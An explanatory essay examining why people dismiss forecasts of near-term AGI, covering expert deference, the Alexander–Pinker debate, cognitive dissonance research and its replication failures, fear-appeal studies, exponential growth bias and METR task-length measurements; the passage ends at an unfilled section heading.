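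Someone who applies this policy to AI may have good reason to ignore Maria's arguments, but not to conclude that she is wrong. Alexander could defer to a profession that agreed about Velikovsky, but informed people disagree by decades about when AGI might arrive. A person who defers to them therefore gets a wide range of dates, some of them close. Alexander also overstates his rule when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a clever amateur historian was right. Ignoring an argument leaves the listener in the example at 5 percent rather than moving him to zero.

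### When the doubters were wrong

AI forecasters have also underestimated progress, as Todd found when he scored recent predictions. In 2021, Kokotajlo made predictions about the years to 2026, and even Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical ones "eerily accurate". His predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities are easier to predict than consequences, but the accurate technical predictions are a reason not to dismiss all AI forecasts because of Dartmouth.

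A public quarrel in September 2026 was partly about such mistakes. Alexander, who by then put the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 percent, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined what he considered a spectator sport and replied with an open letter, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wants to address them with careful safety engineering and independent oversight. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

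In his answer, Alexander reviewed Pinker's earlier statements. In 2022 both joined a debate about why the language models of the time could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds one. Alexander expected larger models to get this right and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not infer that a person who was alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially.

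They also disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that the AI systems that are best at one task tend to be best at the rest, and cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability. A sceptical essay in Persuasion (2026) relies on the intuition that virtually every real process settles into an equilibrium, so AI cannot keep improving itself without limit. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how capable AI will be when it stops improving.

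Alexander's examples are a strong reason to distrust people who point to a task AI can't do today and assume it will remain unable to do it. But the examples don't show when AGI will arrive, since each model could be better than the last whether AI matches people in 2028 or in 2045. They also don't show whether a very intelligent AI would want to dominate anyone. Alexander chose which of Pinker's statements to quote, and he has his own forecasts to defend, having helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. His evidence from benchmarks won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think benchmarks miss most of what professionals do. Passing the bar exam, for example, shows that an AI remembers the law, which is a small part of a lawyer's job.

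### Biases among believers

People who expect AGI soon can also be biased. In his essay on learned helplessness, which is not about AI, Alexander says he thinks that clever people who have never been harmed by believing a bad argument are the most likely to follow one to an extreme conclusion. His example is terrorists, many of whom were engineers. His point may apply to predictions of AGI too, because many early warnings about AI came from the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason their way past bias and often admire people who act on strange conclusions.

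Group conformity could make this worse. People who find the arguments convincing go to work with others who do. A newcomer may find that all thirty of her colleagues expect AGI within five years and mistake this for thirty independent judgements, when most of them have read the same few essays and talked to one another.

But conformity can also produce too much doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor accuse AI researchers of herding around popular ideas, and their main example is the field's decades-long neglect of neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. In 2018, Critch's academic colleagues would barely mention extinction in print for fear of looking weird. Now that heads of companies predict AGI within a few years, it is easier to make that prediction in public, and in some offices it may be awkward to disagree. None of these writers measured how strong the pressure to conform is in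 either direction.

Stories about the end of the world may also appeal to people regardless of the evidence. The Palladium writer argues that people want far more technological apocalypses than they get, and compares the psychological effects on believers with those of Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgement. The Persuasion essayist adds that everyone already knows the plot from science fiction. That familiarity could make a forecast seem more likely than the evidence warrants, but it can also make the forecast sound silly, as it did to one of Ivanov's readers. The Palladium writer accepts that people have to judge each prediction on its own reasoning, however much they enjoy it.

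### Telling reasoned doubt from avoidance

A person who has thought about short timelines and rejected them can look much like a person who doesn't want to think about them. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change their mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say some results would not count, such as persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. But they make their main claim harder to disprove than these two predictions. In their guide, they call it almost tautological and tell readers that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make them doubt it. Data on how much people use AI would be a fairer test. If AI use rose from a few percent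 of working hours to half of them within three years, it would be hard to maintain that diffusion takes decades.

Doubters who set a harder test each time AI passes one may be avoiding the conclusion, but they may also have learned that the old test was a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to climbers who reach what they thought was the summit and see a higher one behind it. It is a better sign when doubters admit they were surprised, as Pinker did, and become less sure of their next prediction.

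This question is harder for people without technical knowledge to answer. Someone who follows Alexander's policy will refuse to listen to the argument, which looks exactly like avoidance. Such a person may not be able to name a test result that would change their mind, but could still name someone whose opinion would. Tom might say he would think again if Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds, or if his employer stopped hiring clerks. It would also help to know how he treats forecasts he likes. If he laughs at Maria because predictions about AI always fail, but believes a headline saying that AI will cure cancer by 2030, he probably has another reason for dismissing her claim.

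Believers should have to answer the same question. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument or central text for critics to answer. The three have a stake in the dispute, since their opponents say the three's own work will destroy the world. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. That reply has some force when the subject is extinction, which nobody can safely test, but much less when it is office work. Maria could write down now what she expects AI to be doing in an ordinary office by the end of next year, and how many years she will add to her forecast if it isn't.

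## Does cognitive dissonance explain the dismissal?

PauseAI and Meindertsma both say cognitive dissonance leads people to dismiss warnings about AI. The psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory in 1957, and most psychology textbooks cover it. Much of its fame comes from an experiment with bored students at Stanford and a book about an Illinois group that was waiting for a flying saucer. Researchers have since found serious problems with the book and with the kind of experiment that grew out of the Stanford one.

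### From inconsistency to disbelief

In Festinger's theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, or when they have done something that conflicts with what they think, so they try to get rid of the inconsistency. They may change a belief, change their behaviour, find an extra justification, or decide that the matter isn't very important.

Maria's sister Elena has saved $200 a month for her ten-year-old son's university education since he was born, $24,000 so far, and has gone without holidays to do it. If Maria is right, AI will be able to do most of the office jobs that a degree leads to before the boy is fourteen. Elena may now feel that her sacrifices make less sense.

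Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, describe how large such a feeling should be. Take one thing that Elena knows, namely that she is saving for a degree. Add up the importance of everything she believes that conflicts with it (D), and of everything that supports it (C). The size of the dissonance then depends on this fraction:

D ÷ (D + C)

Suppose Maria's forecast has a weight of 6 against the saving, and Elena's belief that university broadens the mind has a weight of 2 in its favour. These weights are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure in a parent, but they show how each response would help.

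| Elena's response | What she might think or do | D | C | D ÷ (D + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | She worries | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Change a belief | "Maria is almost certainly wrong." | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Change her behaviour | She moves the money to an account her son can use for anything | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Add a justification | "He'll also make friends for life there." | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Play the matter down | "Young people always find some kind of work." | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

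Elena dismisses the forecast only if she changes her belief about it. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the similar example of Paul, who eats meat against his own values and might convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. But Paul could also stop eating meat, and Elena could move her money in an afternoon. Festinger's theory doesn't predict which of these a person will do, so whether Elena laughs at Maria, changes her savings plan or shrugs, someone can say afterwards that she was reducing dissonance.

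### The students who said the tasks were fun

Festinger and Carlsmith dealt with this problem by designing an experiment that left people few ways to reduce their dissonance. They wanted to test the counterintuitive prediction that when someone is paid to say something they don't believe, a small payment should change their opinion more than a large one. A large payment is a good justification for the lie (a large C), so it leaves little dissonance, while a payment that is only just enough leaves a lot. In 1953 another psychologist, Herbert Kelman, had expected larger rewards to change opinions more, but his data showed the opposite.

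The participants were 71 male students. Each spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told all but a control group that his usual assistant couldn't come, and asked them to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. He offered some students $1 for this and others $20, which was a lot of money in 1959. The next participant was a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters. When she said a friend had found the experiment boring, most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

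Afterwards, an interviewer who claimed to be evaluating experiments for the psychology department asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The interviewer did not know which group each student was in. The control group averaged −0.45, students who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35. If the size of the payment made no difference, a gap this large between the two paid groups would appear about three times in a hundred.

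This experiment had only 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of the 71, including seven of the 27 in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. Some had become suspicious or turned the money down, and two in the $1 group had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Those two could hardly feel dissonance about a lie they hadn't told. But they may have disliked the tasks more than anyone else, in which case leaving them out raised the $1 group's average.

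Small groups are another problem. Researchers often express the difference between two averages as Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The difference between the $1 and $20 groups is about 0.7. With 20 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, most experiments of this size will miss it, and those that find it will greatly overestimate it.

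### What happened when 39 laboratories tried

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they could refuse and simply telling the others to start. People who had been reminded could not tell themselves that they had no choice, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinion more. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper used this method, called induced compliance, with ten students per group and found a very large effect (d = 2.4).

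For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues preregistered a much larger experiment based on that one and recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In nearly all of them, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. Some students wrote arguments for the rise after a reminder that they were free to refuse, and others wrote them because the experimenter told them to. A comparison group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. The table shows the average ratings. Support and freedom are rated from 1 to 9, and discomfort and conflict from 1 to 5.

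| What the students did | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy before | Support after | Felt uncomfortable | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The students who were free to refuse noticed that they could, but they ended up no more favourable than those who had no choice. This is strong evidence against the many versions of the theory in which people change their minds because they feel responsible for what they chose to do.

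Arguing for the fees did make students more favourable to them, by about half a point compared with students who had written about something else (d = 0.26). If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who had argued for the fees would be more favourable than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 57 times in 100. With an effect as large as Croyle and Cooper's, it would be about 95 times in 100. An experiment with 20 people per group would detect an effect of 0.26 only about one time in eight.

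The students who argued for higher fees were still firmly against them, at 2.6 out of 9. Five minutes of writing is a much smaller commitment than ten years of saving, so a real sacrifice might change opinions more. But this experiment gives no evidence that dissonance can reverse a person's opinion.

The evidence about discomfort is mixed. Students who argued against their own view did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But the most uncomfortable students were the least favourable to the policy, when they should have moved furthest towards it if discomfort had pushed them to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result, because they had not designed the experiment to test it and because people who have already changed their minds may report less discomfort. Students who hated the idea of higher fees may also have found the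 essay more unpleasant and been harder to persuade.

The students may have moved half a point simply because they spent five minutes thinking of good reasons for higher fees and found a few of them persuasive. Festinger and Carlsmith knew of this possibility, since two earlier studies had found that people who improvised a speech against their own opinion changed that opinion more than people who only read one out. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule it out. If this explanation is right, the students were persuaded by reasons, although one-sided ones, without any need for discomfort.

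They did not repeat the experiment with the dollars, so the effect of payment could still be real. But in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics of the replication, Sleegers (2024) reports that dissonance studies commonly have samples too small to reliably detect the effects being studied and seldom follow open-science practices, such as sharing data.

All of these experiments also differ importantly from the dismissal of AI, because the students changed an opinion to fit what they had just said. If Elena dismisses Maria's forecast, she keeps an opinion she already had, despite a reason to give it up.

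### The flood that didn't come

The book about the flying saucers is closer to Elena's situation. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that they would rescue her followers first. Festinger, his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

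In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Riecken and Schachter reported that the group had done little to win converts before its prophecy failed, but believed as firmly as ever afterwards and set out to convince others. They argued that the members had given up too much to admit a mistake, and that spreading the belief reassured them it was true.

Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that this account is largely false. He drew on the researchers' own notes, which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed. The group had been looking for followers for months before the predicted flood. In August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. One observer recorded Martin as saying that her job until the cataclysm was to gather people in. An observer who visited on Christmas Day, after the flood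 had failed to arrive, saw no recruiting. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Members believed that one of them, "Brother Henry" Riecken, was spiritually important, and he encouraged them. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, told him, "I've cut every bridge," and "I can't afford to doubt." Laughead was comforting a man he took for a wavering friend, though his words describe dissonance very well. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin began to write the message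 about the cancelled flood.

Kelly adds that later researchers who observed other groups whose prophecies failed generally didn't see what Festinger had described. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start recruiting. A Baha'i group shrank and became less enthusiastic. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment.

This undermines the claim that people who are proved wrong tend to believe more strongly and preach harder, but it does less damage to the idea that people protect a belief they have made sacrifices for. Martin and Laughead went on believing in messages from extraterrestrials, and Kelly found no record that Laughead formally withdrew the prophecy. Gulyas, a commentator quoted in The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails*, thinks Kelly pays too little attention to this and overstates how much the study's flaws harm the concept of dissonance.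 Laughead later suggested that perhaps it was the group's spirits that had been lifted. Kelly counts this as backing down, but Festinger could have counted it as a new justification.

However, keeping a wider belief after a specific prediction fails isn't always a sign of dissonance. A sceptic who said in 2020 that no AI would pass a bar exam within ten years was wrong, but can reasonably still think AGI is decades away, because one failed prediction is only modest evidence about the larger question. Someone who expected AGI by 2025 can reasonably keep their wider belief for the same reason.

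In the argument over Kelly's article and the replication, some people have applied dissonance theory to the writers and researchers involved. Harmon-Jones, one of the theory's leading researchers, objected to a sceptical article in The New Yorker and said its writer had avoided inconvenient information, as the theory predicts. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion, a reader pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and went out to win converts to their theory. Both remarks may be fair, but they show how easy it is to accuse an opponent of dissonance, so listeners should be careful when PauseAI does it.

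### Who would feel it about AI?

Dissonance can explain why someone dismisses a short timeline only if the timeline conflicts with something that person has done or stands for. Tom has never thought that AI would soon do office work, and he hasn't arranged his life around the question. When his sister Maria speaks, he learns that she disagrees with him, which has probably happened before. He can dismiss what she says without any discomfort.

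PauseAI uses a broader version of the theory, in which any idea too different from a person's existing beliefs makes them uncomfortable. It says a warning about AI would challenge people's beliefs that technology is easy to control, that clever people in charge will make sure everything is all right, and that their children will grow old. People would like these to be true, but anyone who weighs evidence carefully will also resist a claim that contradicts much of what they know, so resistance alone doesn't show discomfort. The belief about children also concerns death, and fear of death could make people avoid the subject even without a conflict between beliefs.

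The theory is more plausible for people who have made a commitment that would look foolish if the forecast were right. Elena is one, and others might be a third-year translation student or a professor who has repeatedly told interviewers that language models are a dead end.

A short timeline is generally good news for AI developers, the usual example of dissonance, because it means their work is succeeding and helps their employers raise money. They have more to fear from the claim that their work is dangerous. Dissonance would therefore make developers more inclined to agree with Maria about the three years and to disagree with people who are afraid of what comes next. Bengio was also talking about danger rather than timelines when he explained why he had avoided the subject.

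A developer who begins to worry has the same options as Elena, any of which might be correct. They can decide that the danger is exaggerated, or resign, as Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon did. They can also reason that someone less careful would build the technology anyway, or that their own team only works on the search function.

Bengio and Hinton also don't fit the theory well. Few people had invested more in AI, yet both changed their minds in public. Their commitment may have delayed the change, as Bengio suspects it did for him, but it didn't prevent it. PauseAI observes that some of the fiercest deniers of the risk are AI researchers. But some of the people who warn about it most loudly are AI researchers too, and PauseAI doesn't compare researchers with other professions.

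### Money, silence and who takes the job

Developers can also have a financial conflict of interest, which should affect them differently from dissonance. If money biases them, the best paid should be the most dismissive of danger, because they have the most to lose. If dissonance biases them, the best paid should have the least need to persuade themselves, like Festinger and Carlsmith's better-paid students, because a huge salary is enough to justify doing something they have doubts about. Those who turned down better pay elsewhere to help humanity should be the most uncomfortable. A researcher could compare developers who do similar work for different pay, although salaries also differ with seniority and with how much a person believes in the company.

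Some developers may believe more than they say. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher whom PauseAI quotes, recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Festinger and Carlsmith used an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment to find out what students really thought, and a study of AI developers would need anonymous answers for the same reason. If developers were calm in public but worried in private, dissonance would not explain their public calm, because they would not have talked themselves out of the worry.

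People who think AI is dangerous are less likely to take a job building it, and some developers who come to think so leave. The developers who remain would worry less than average even if none of them had ever changed their mind. To separate this selection effect from dissonance, a researcher would have to ask the same people how worried they are before they take the job and again a few years later.

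Commitments can bias believers in short timelines as well. Someone who has dropped out of university or stopped paying into a pension because they expect AGI in 2027 will have a hard time if it hasn't come by the end of that year. Some believers may set a new date and carry on, as the Palladium writer who compared them with Christians awaiting the Last Judgement might expect. But given Kelly's work, *When Prophecy Fails* is a poor reason to expect them to become more convinced, and the later studies of religious groups suggest that many would drift away.

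### Telling dissonance from wishes and doubts

People often confuse cognitive dissonance with motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. Dissonance can lead to motivated reasoning, but wanting a conclusion to be true is enough on its own. Ivanov's mother wanted him to be wrong about the risks of AI, and she could want that even if his warning made nothing she had done look foolish. Motivated reasoning can also lead people to accept a short timeline, as when someone who hates their job is too quick to believe that AI is about to abolish it.

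Dissonance, motivated reasoning and ordinary doubt can all make a person say "I don't believe it", but each implies something different about who will say it and what would change their answer.

| Question | If it is dissonance | If it is motivated reasoning | If it is ordinary doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who doubts a short timeline most? | People whose past sacrifices or public statements it makes look mistaken | People who would dislike the result, whatever they have done before | People who know of little evidence for it or good evidence against it |
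| What happens when Elena learns that her son can spend the fund on anything? | She doubts the forecast less, because her saving makes sense either way | She may go on doubting, because she still wants him to have a career | Her opinion stays the same |
| How does a person react to a forecast that AI will soon make them rich? | They have no special reason to doubt it, unless it makes a past choice look foolish | They believe it too easily | They doubt it as much as an unwelcome forecast with the same evidence behind it |

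Listening to someone argue is usually not enough to tell which it is. If Elena searches an article that supports Maria for mistakes but immediately accepts one that supports Tom, she may be protecting the conclusion she wants. But someone who honestly gives a forecast a 5 percent chance of being true should also expect to find more mistakes in the article that supports it. Motivated reasoning shows when a person's standard changes with their wishes while the evidence and their starting beliefs stay the same.

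PauseAI and Meindertsma didn't measure any of this in the people they describe. Menon and Zhang's survey asked people how much they worried about losing work, which is different from discomfort at one's own inconsistency.

A more direct test would take parents who are already saving for university and ask a random half of them to write down what they have given up to do it. All the parents would then read the same forecast, rate how likely it is and say how uncomfortable they feel. Because both halves see the same evidence, ordinary doubt would not explain a difference between their answers. If dissonance matters, the reminded parents should feel worse and find the forecast less likely. The reminder might also strengthen their wish that the forecast is wrong, so some parents, also chosen at random, should first learn that their children could use the money for anything. If the reminder then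 has no effect, dissonance is the better explanation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Vaidis and colleagues found, the experimenter would need about 230 parents in each group being compared.

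## Do fear, unfamiliar growth and other people's calm explain it better?

Tom has no commitment that the forecast makes look foolish, so cognitive dissonance doesn't explain his reaction. Three other explanations might. Maria's forecast may frighten him without giving him anything to do about it. He may have no feel for how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Or he may have noticed that everyone else at the table stayed calm and kept eating.

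Campaigners already rely on some of these ideas. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people respond badly to warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have never experienced anything similar. But it takes these mechanisms from research on other subjects, and even if they are real there, they may have little to do with how people respond to AI.

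### A frightening warning with nothing to do about it

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. Her chapter *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) applies the model to environmental and technological risks.

In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there. If it seems serious, she judges efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the warning contains no information about efficacy, she relies on what she already believes.

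Witte uses skin cancer as an example. Someone who trusts sunscreen and can use it properly will try to control the danger, while someone who thinks it is too late for her will try to control her fear. She may refuse to think about cancer, play it down, or decide that the people warning her are manipulating her.

People switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear when the threat they perceive begins to outweigh how able they feel to respond. Witte calls this the critical point. Suppose Ana rates her ability to cope with AI at 5 out of 10. As her rating of the threat rises to 5, she becomes more willing to prepare. At 6, she stops preparing and looks for a way to feel less afraid. This is why Witte thinks a stronger warning can help one person and put off another who feels less able to respond.

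This is close to Meindertsma's explanation that people resist warnings about AI because they feel powerless. It also leads to a testable prediction that frightening messages about AI will cause more avoidance when they don't include a useful action.

But the same model could also explain Tom's laughter without fear. People who see little threat don go on to judge efficacy, so they have no fear to control. Witte illustrates this with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health and environmental officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public hardly responded, because people underestimated the harm and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. Tom may be treating AI the way the public treated radon, and so may the roughly half of US workers who see almost no risk of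 losing their own job to generative AI.

Witte's categories can also be hard to apply. She counts both ignoring a nearby nuclear reactor and protesting angrily against it as ways of controlling fear. But a protest may be the only thing a neighbour can do about the danger. By her standard, a PauseAI demonstration might also count as controlling fear rather than dealing with the danger.

Frightened people don't always avoid the subject. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident. Only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, but 40 percent wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. Another 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity.

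### What frightening messages do in experiments

Psychologists have tested frightening messages hundreds of times, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none, and calculated how far the frightening message had moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what it recommended.

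On average, frightening messages moved people a little (d = 0.29), about as much as arguing for higher tuition fees moved the students in the dissonance replication. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it, and 0.21 when it didn't.

Witte was therefore right that efficacy messages go with better results. But frightening messages without them still helped slightly, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average. Single experiments did sometimes have negative results. In one on bulimia, a warning had an effect of −0.60 without an efficacy message and +1.40 with one. Witte would expect that pattern, but each figure came from only 22 people, and the negative one could easily be due to chance.

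Tannenbaum and colleagues also examined whether a message can be too frightening. In 21 samples, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). The margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. The average could also hide a point at which messages become too frightening, if only helpless people reach it.

These results are about whether people moved towards a recommendation, which is not quite the same as whether they denied the threat. Witte and Allen looked at denial more directly in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) and found the most defensive responses, such as avoidance, when a strong warning gave people little reason to think they could do anything effective about the threat. This is the best evidence for the fear explanation, because it concerns the reaction that campaigners describe.

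It is less clear which part of efficacy matters. Bigsby and Albarracín point out in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022) that earlier research had not properly estimated what each part contributes. The distinction matters a great deal for AI. Ana can easily write to a politician, so her self-efficacy is high, but she may doubt that the letter will change anything, in which case her response efficacy is low.

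These experiments fit AI poorly in other ways too. A smoker who sees a warning without advice already knows he could stop smoking, so leaving efficacy out of the message doesn't put him in the position of someone who can do very little. Few people dispute that smoking is dangerous, whereas informed people disagree by decades about when AGI might arrive. Only 13 of the 248 samples dealt with the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, but the range of uncertainty around it extended almost to zero.

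Efficacy beliefs seem to play only a small part in whether people avoid information about risks. In a meta-analysis of 52 articles, Liu and Chen found that people with stronger efficacy beliefs avoided such information slightly less (a correlation of −0.11). Information overload had a stronger association with avoidance (0.30). Squaring these correlations shows that efficacy could statistically account for about 1 percent of the variation in avoidance, and overload for about 9 percent. Correlations don't show what causes what, but some people may stop reading about AI because they have already read too much about it.

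### Do people reject reminders of death?

Terror management theory holds that people who are reminded of death feel anxious and protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people will dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a warning of extinction.

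The theory's core experiments have not held up well. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. A project called Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment at many laboratories, with well over a thousand participants, and could not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that had followed advice from researchers behind the original study. Supporters of the theory disputed the team's analysis, and the question isn't settled, but the evidence is too weak to support the claim that much of the public can't take in a warning.

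Tannenbaum and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, but they tested the theory's three predictions about frightening messages, and none held up. In 89 of their samples, the messages used the word "death", and these still moved people in the intended direction, both on the same day (0.16) and more than two weeks later (0.35). On the same day, they had about half the effect of messages that didn't use the word (0.34). That smaller effect could be a trace of the defensiveness the theory describes, but it doesn't show that people rejected the messages.

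The result closest to rejection came when people were asked to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan. The average effect was −0.11 when the message mentioned death and 0.48 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated these as equal because the margins of error overlapped, and a regression led them to the same conclusion. Requiring the margins not to overlap is a strict test, and a direct comparison would put the difference near the border of statistical significance. But the higher figure comes from only six samples.

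Other evidence also counts against the claim about AI. Nearly half of the Americans in the AIMS survey agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, so many people can at least entertain the idea. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because the Second World War was still in its audience's living memory. If that is right, reminders of death are not enough to make people reject a message.

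Besides, Maria talked about office work, not death. Terror management theory might help explain how people respond to existential risk, but it explains little about how they respond to a short timeline unless they hear that as a claim about existential risk.

### Why two years can look shorter than they are

People can also misjudge AI without fearing it. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a fast-growing series and asked them to estimate a later one. Often two thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Instructions about exponential growth didn't improve their estimates.

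Suppose AI can complete software tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. It reaches two hours after the first four months. Someone who expects it to keep growing by an hour every four months would predict seven hours after two years, but six doublings bring it to 64 hours. The last column of the table shows growth that starts at almost the same rate as the doubling but levels off at 20 hours, a ceiling chosen only for illustration.

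| Months | Straight line | Doubling every four months | Levelling off at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 6 | 32 | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7 | 64 | 15.4 |

After eight months the straight-line forecaster is only an hour short, so she has little reason to suspect her method. By the end she forecasts seven hours, which is 57 hours short. The doubling had reached seven hours before the end of the first year.

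The example is close to what METR has measured. METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A doubling every four months would turn 60 minutes into about 285 over the same period. METR corrected its figures in March, lowering recent values by up to 20 percent.

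METR's chart can't show whether the doubling has continued since then. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in the spring of 2026, was at least 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even if the doubling has continued, a model with a 64-hour task length would fail half the tasks of that length.

Two people who fully understand exponential growth can also expect very different things if they assume different doubling times. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate turns one hour into about 295 hours, and the slower one turns it into about 13.

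The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows a rough check on whether the public expects AI to improve in a straight line. At the survey's stricter standard of 80 percent success, the public expected AI to complete tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and eight-hour tasks only in 2037. If task length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours about five months after the end of 2026, in mid-2027. If it instead grew in a straight line from almost nothing in 2019 through 3.25 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in about 2038, close to the public's forecast.

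That is very close to the public's answer, but the match could be a coincidence, and most respondents had probably never seen the series. Superforecasters and experts also gave later dates than the doubling implies, perhaps because they have a milder form of the bias or because they expect progress to slow.

They could have good reasons for expecting that. Wagenaar and Sagaria told people what the numbers had been and asked them to continue the pattern, so there was a correct answer. With AI, we don't know whether the pattern will continue. After four months, nobody could tell the table's last two columns apart by measurement. The spending behind recent progress also can't double forever. If the trend breaks in 2027, someone who drew a straight line may be closer to the truth than someone who drew a curve.

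Exponential growth bias also explains less about Tom than about someone making their own forecast, because Maria had already done the extrapolation and told him the answer was three years. The bias could still make that answer feel absurd, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this happened to readers of *AI 2027*. But they don't show that those readers underestimated growth. Some may have understood exponential growth and doubted that it would continue.

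### When nothing similar comes to mind

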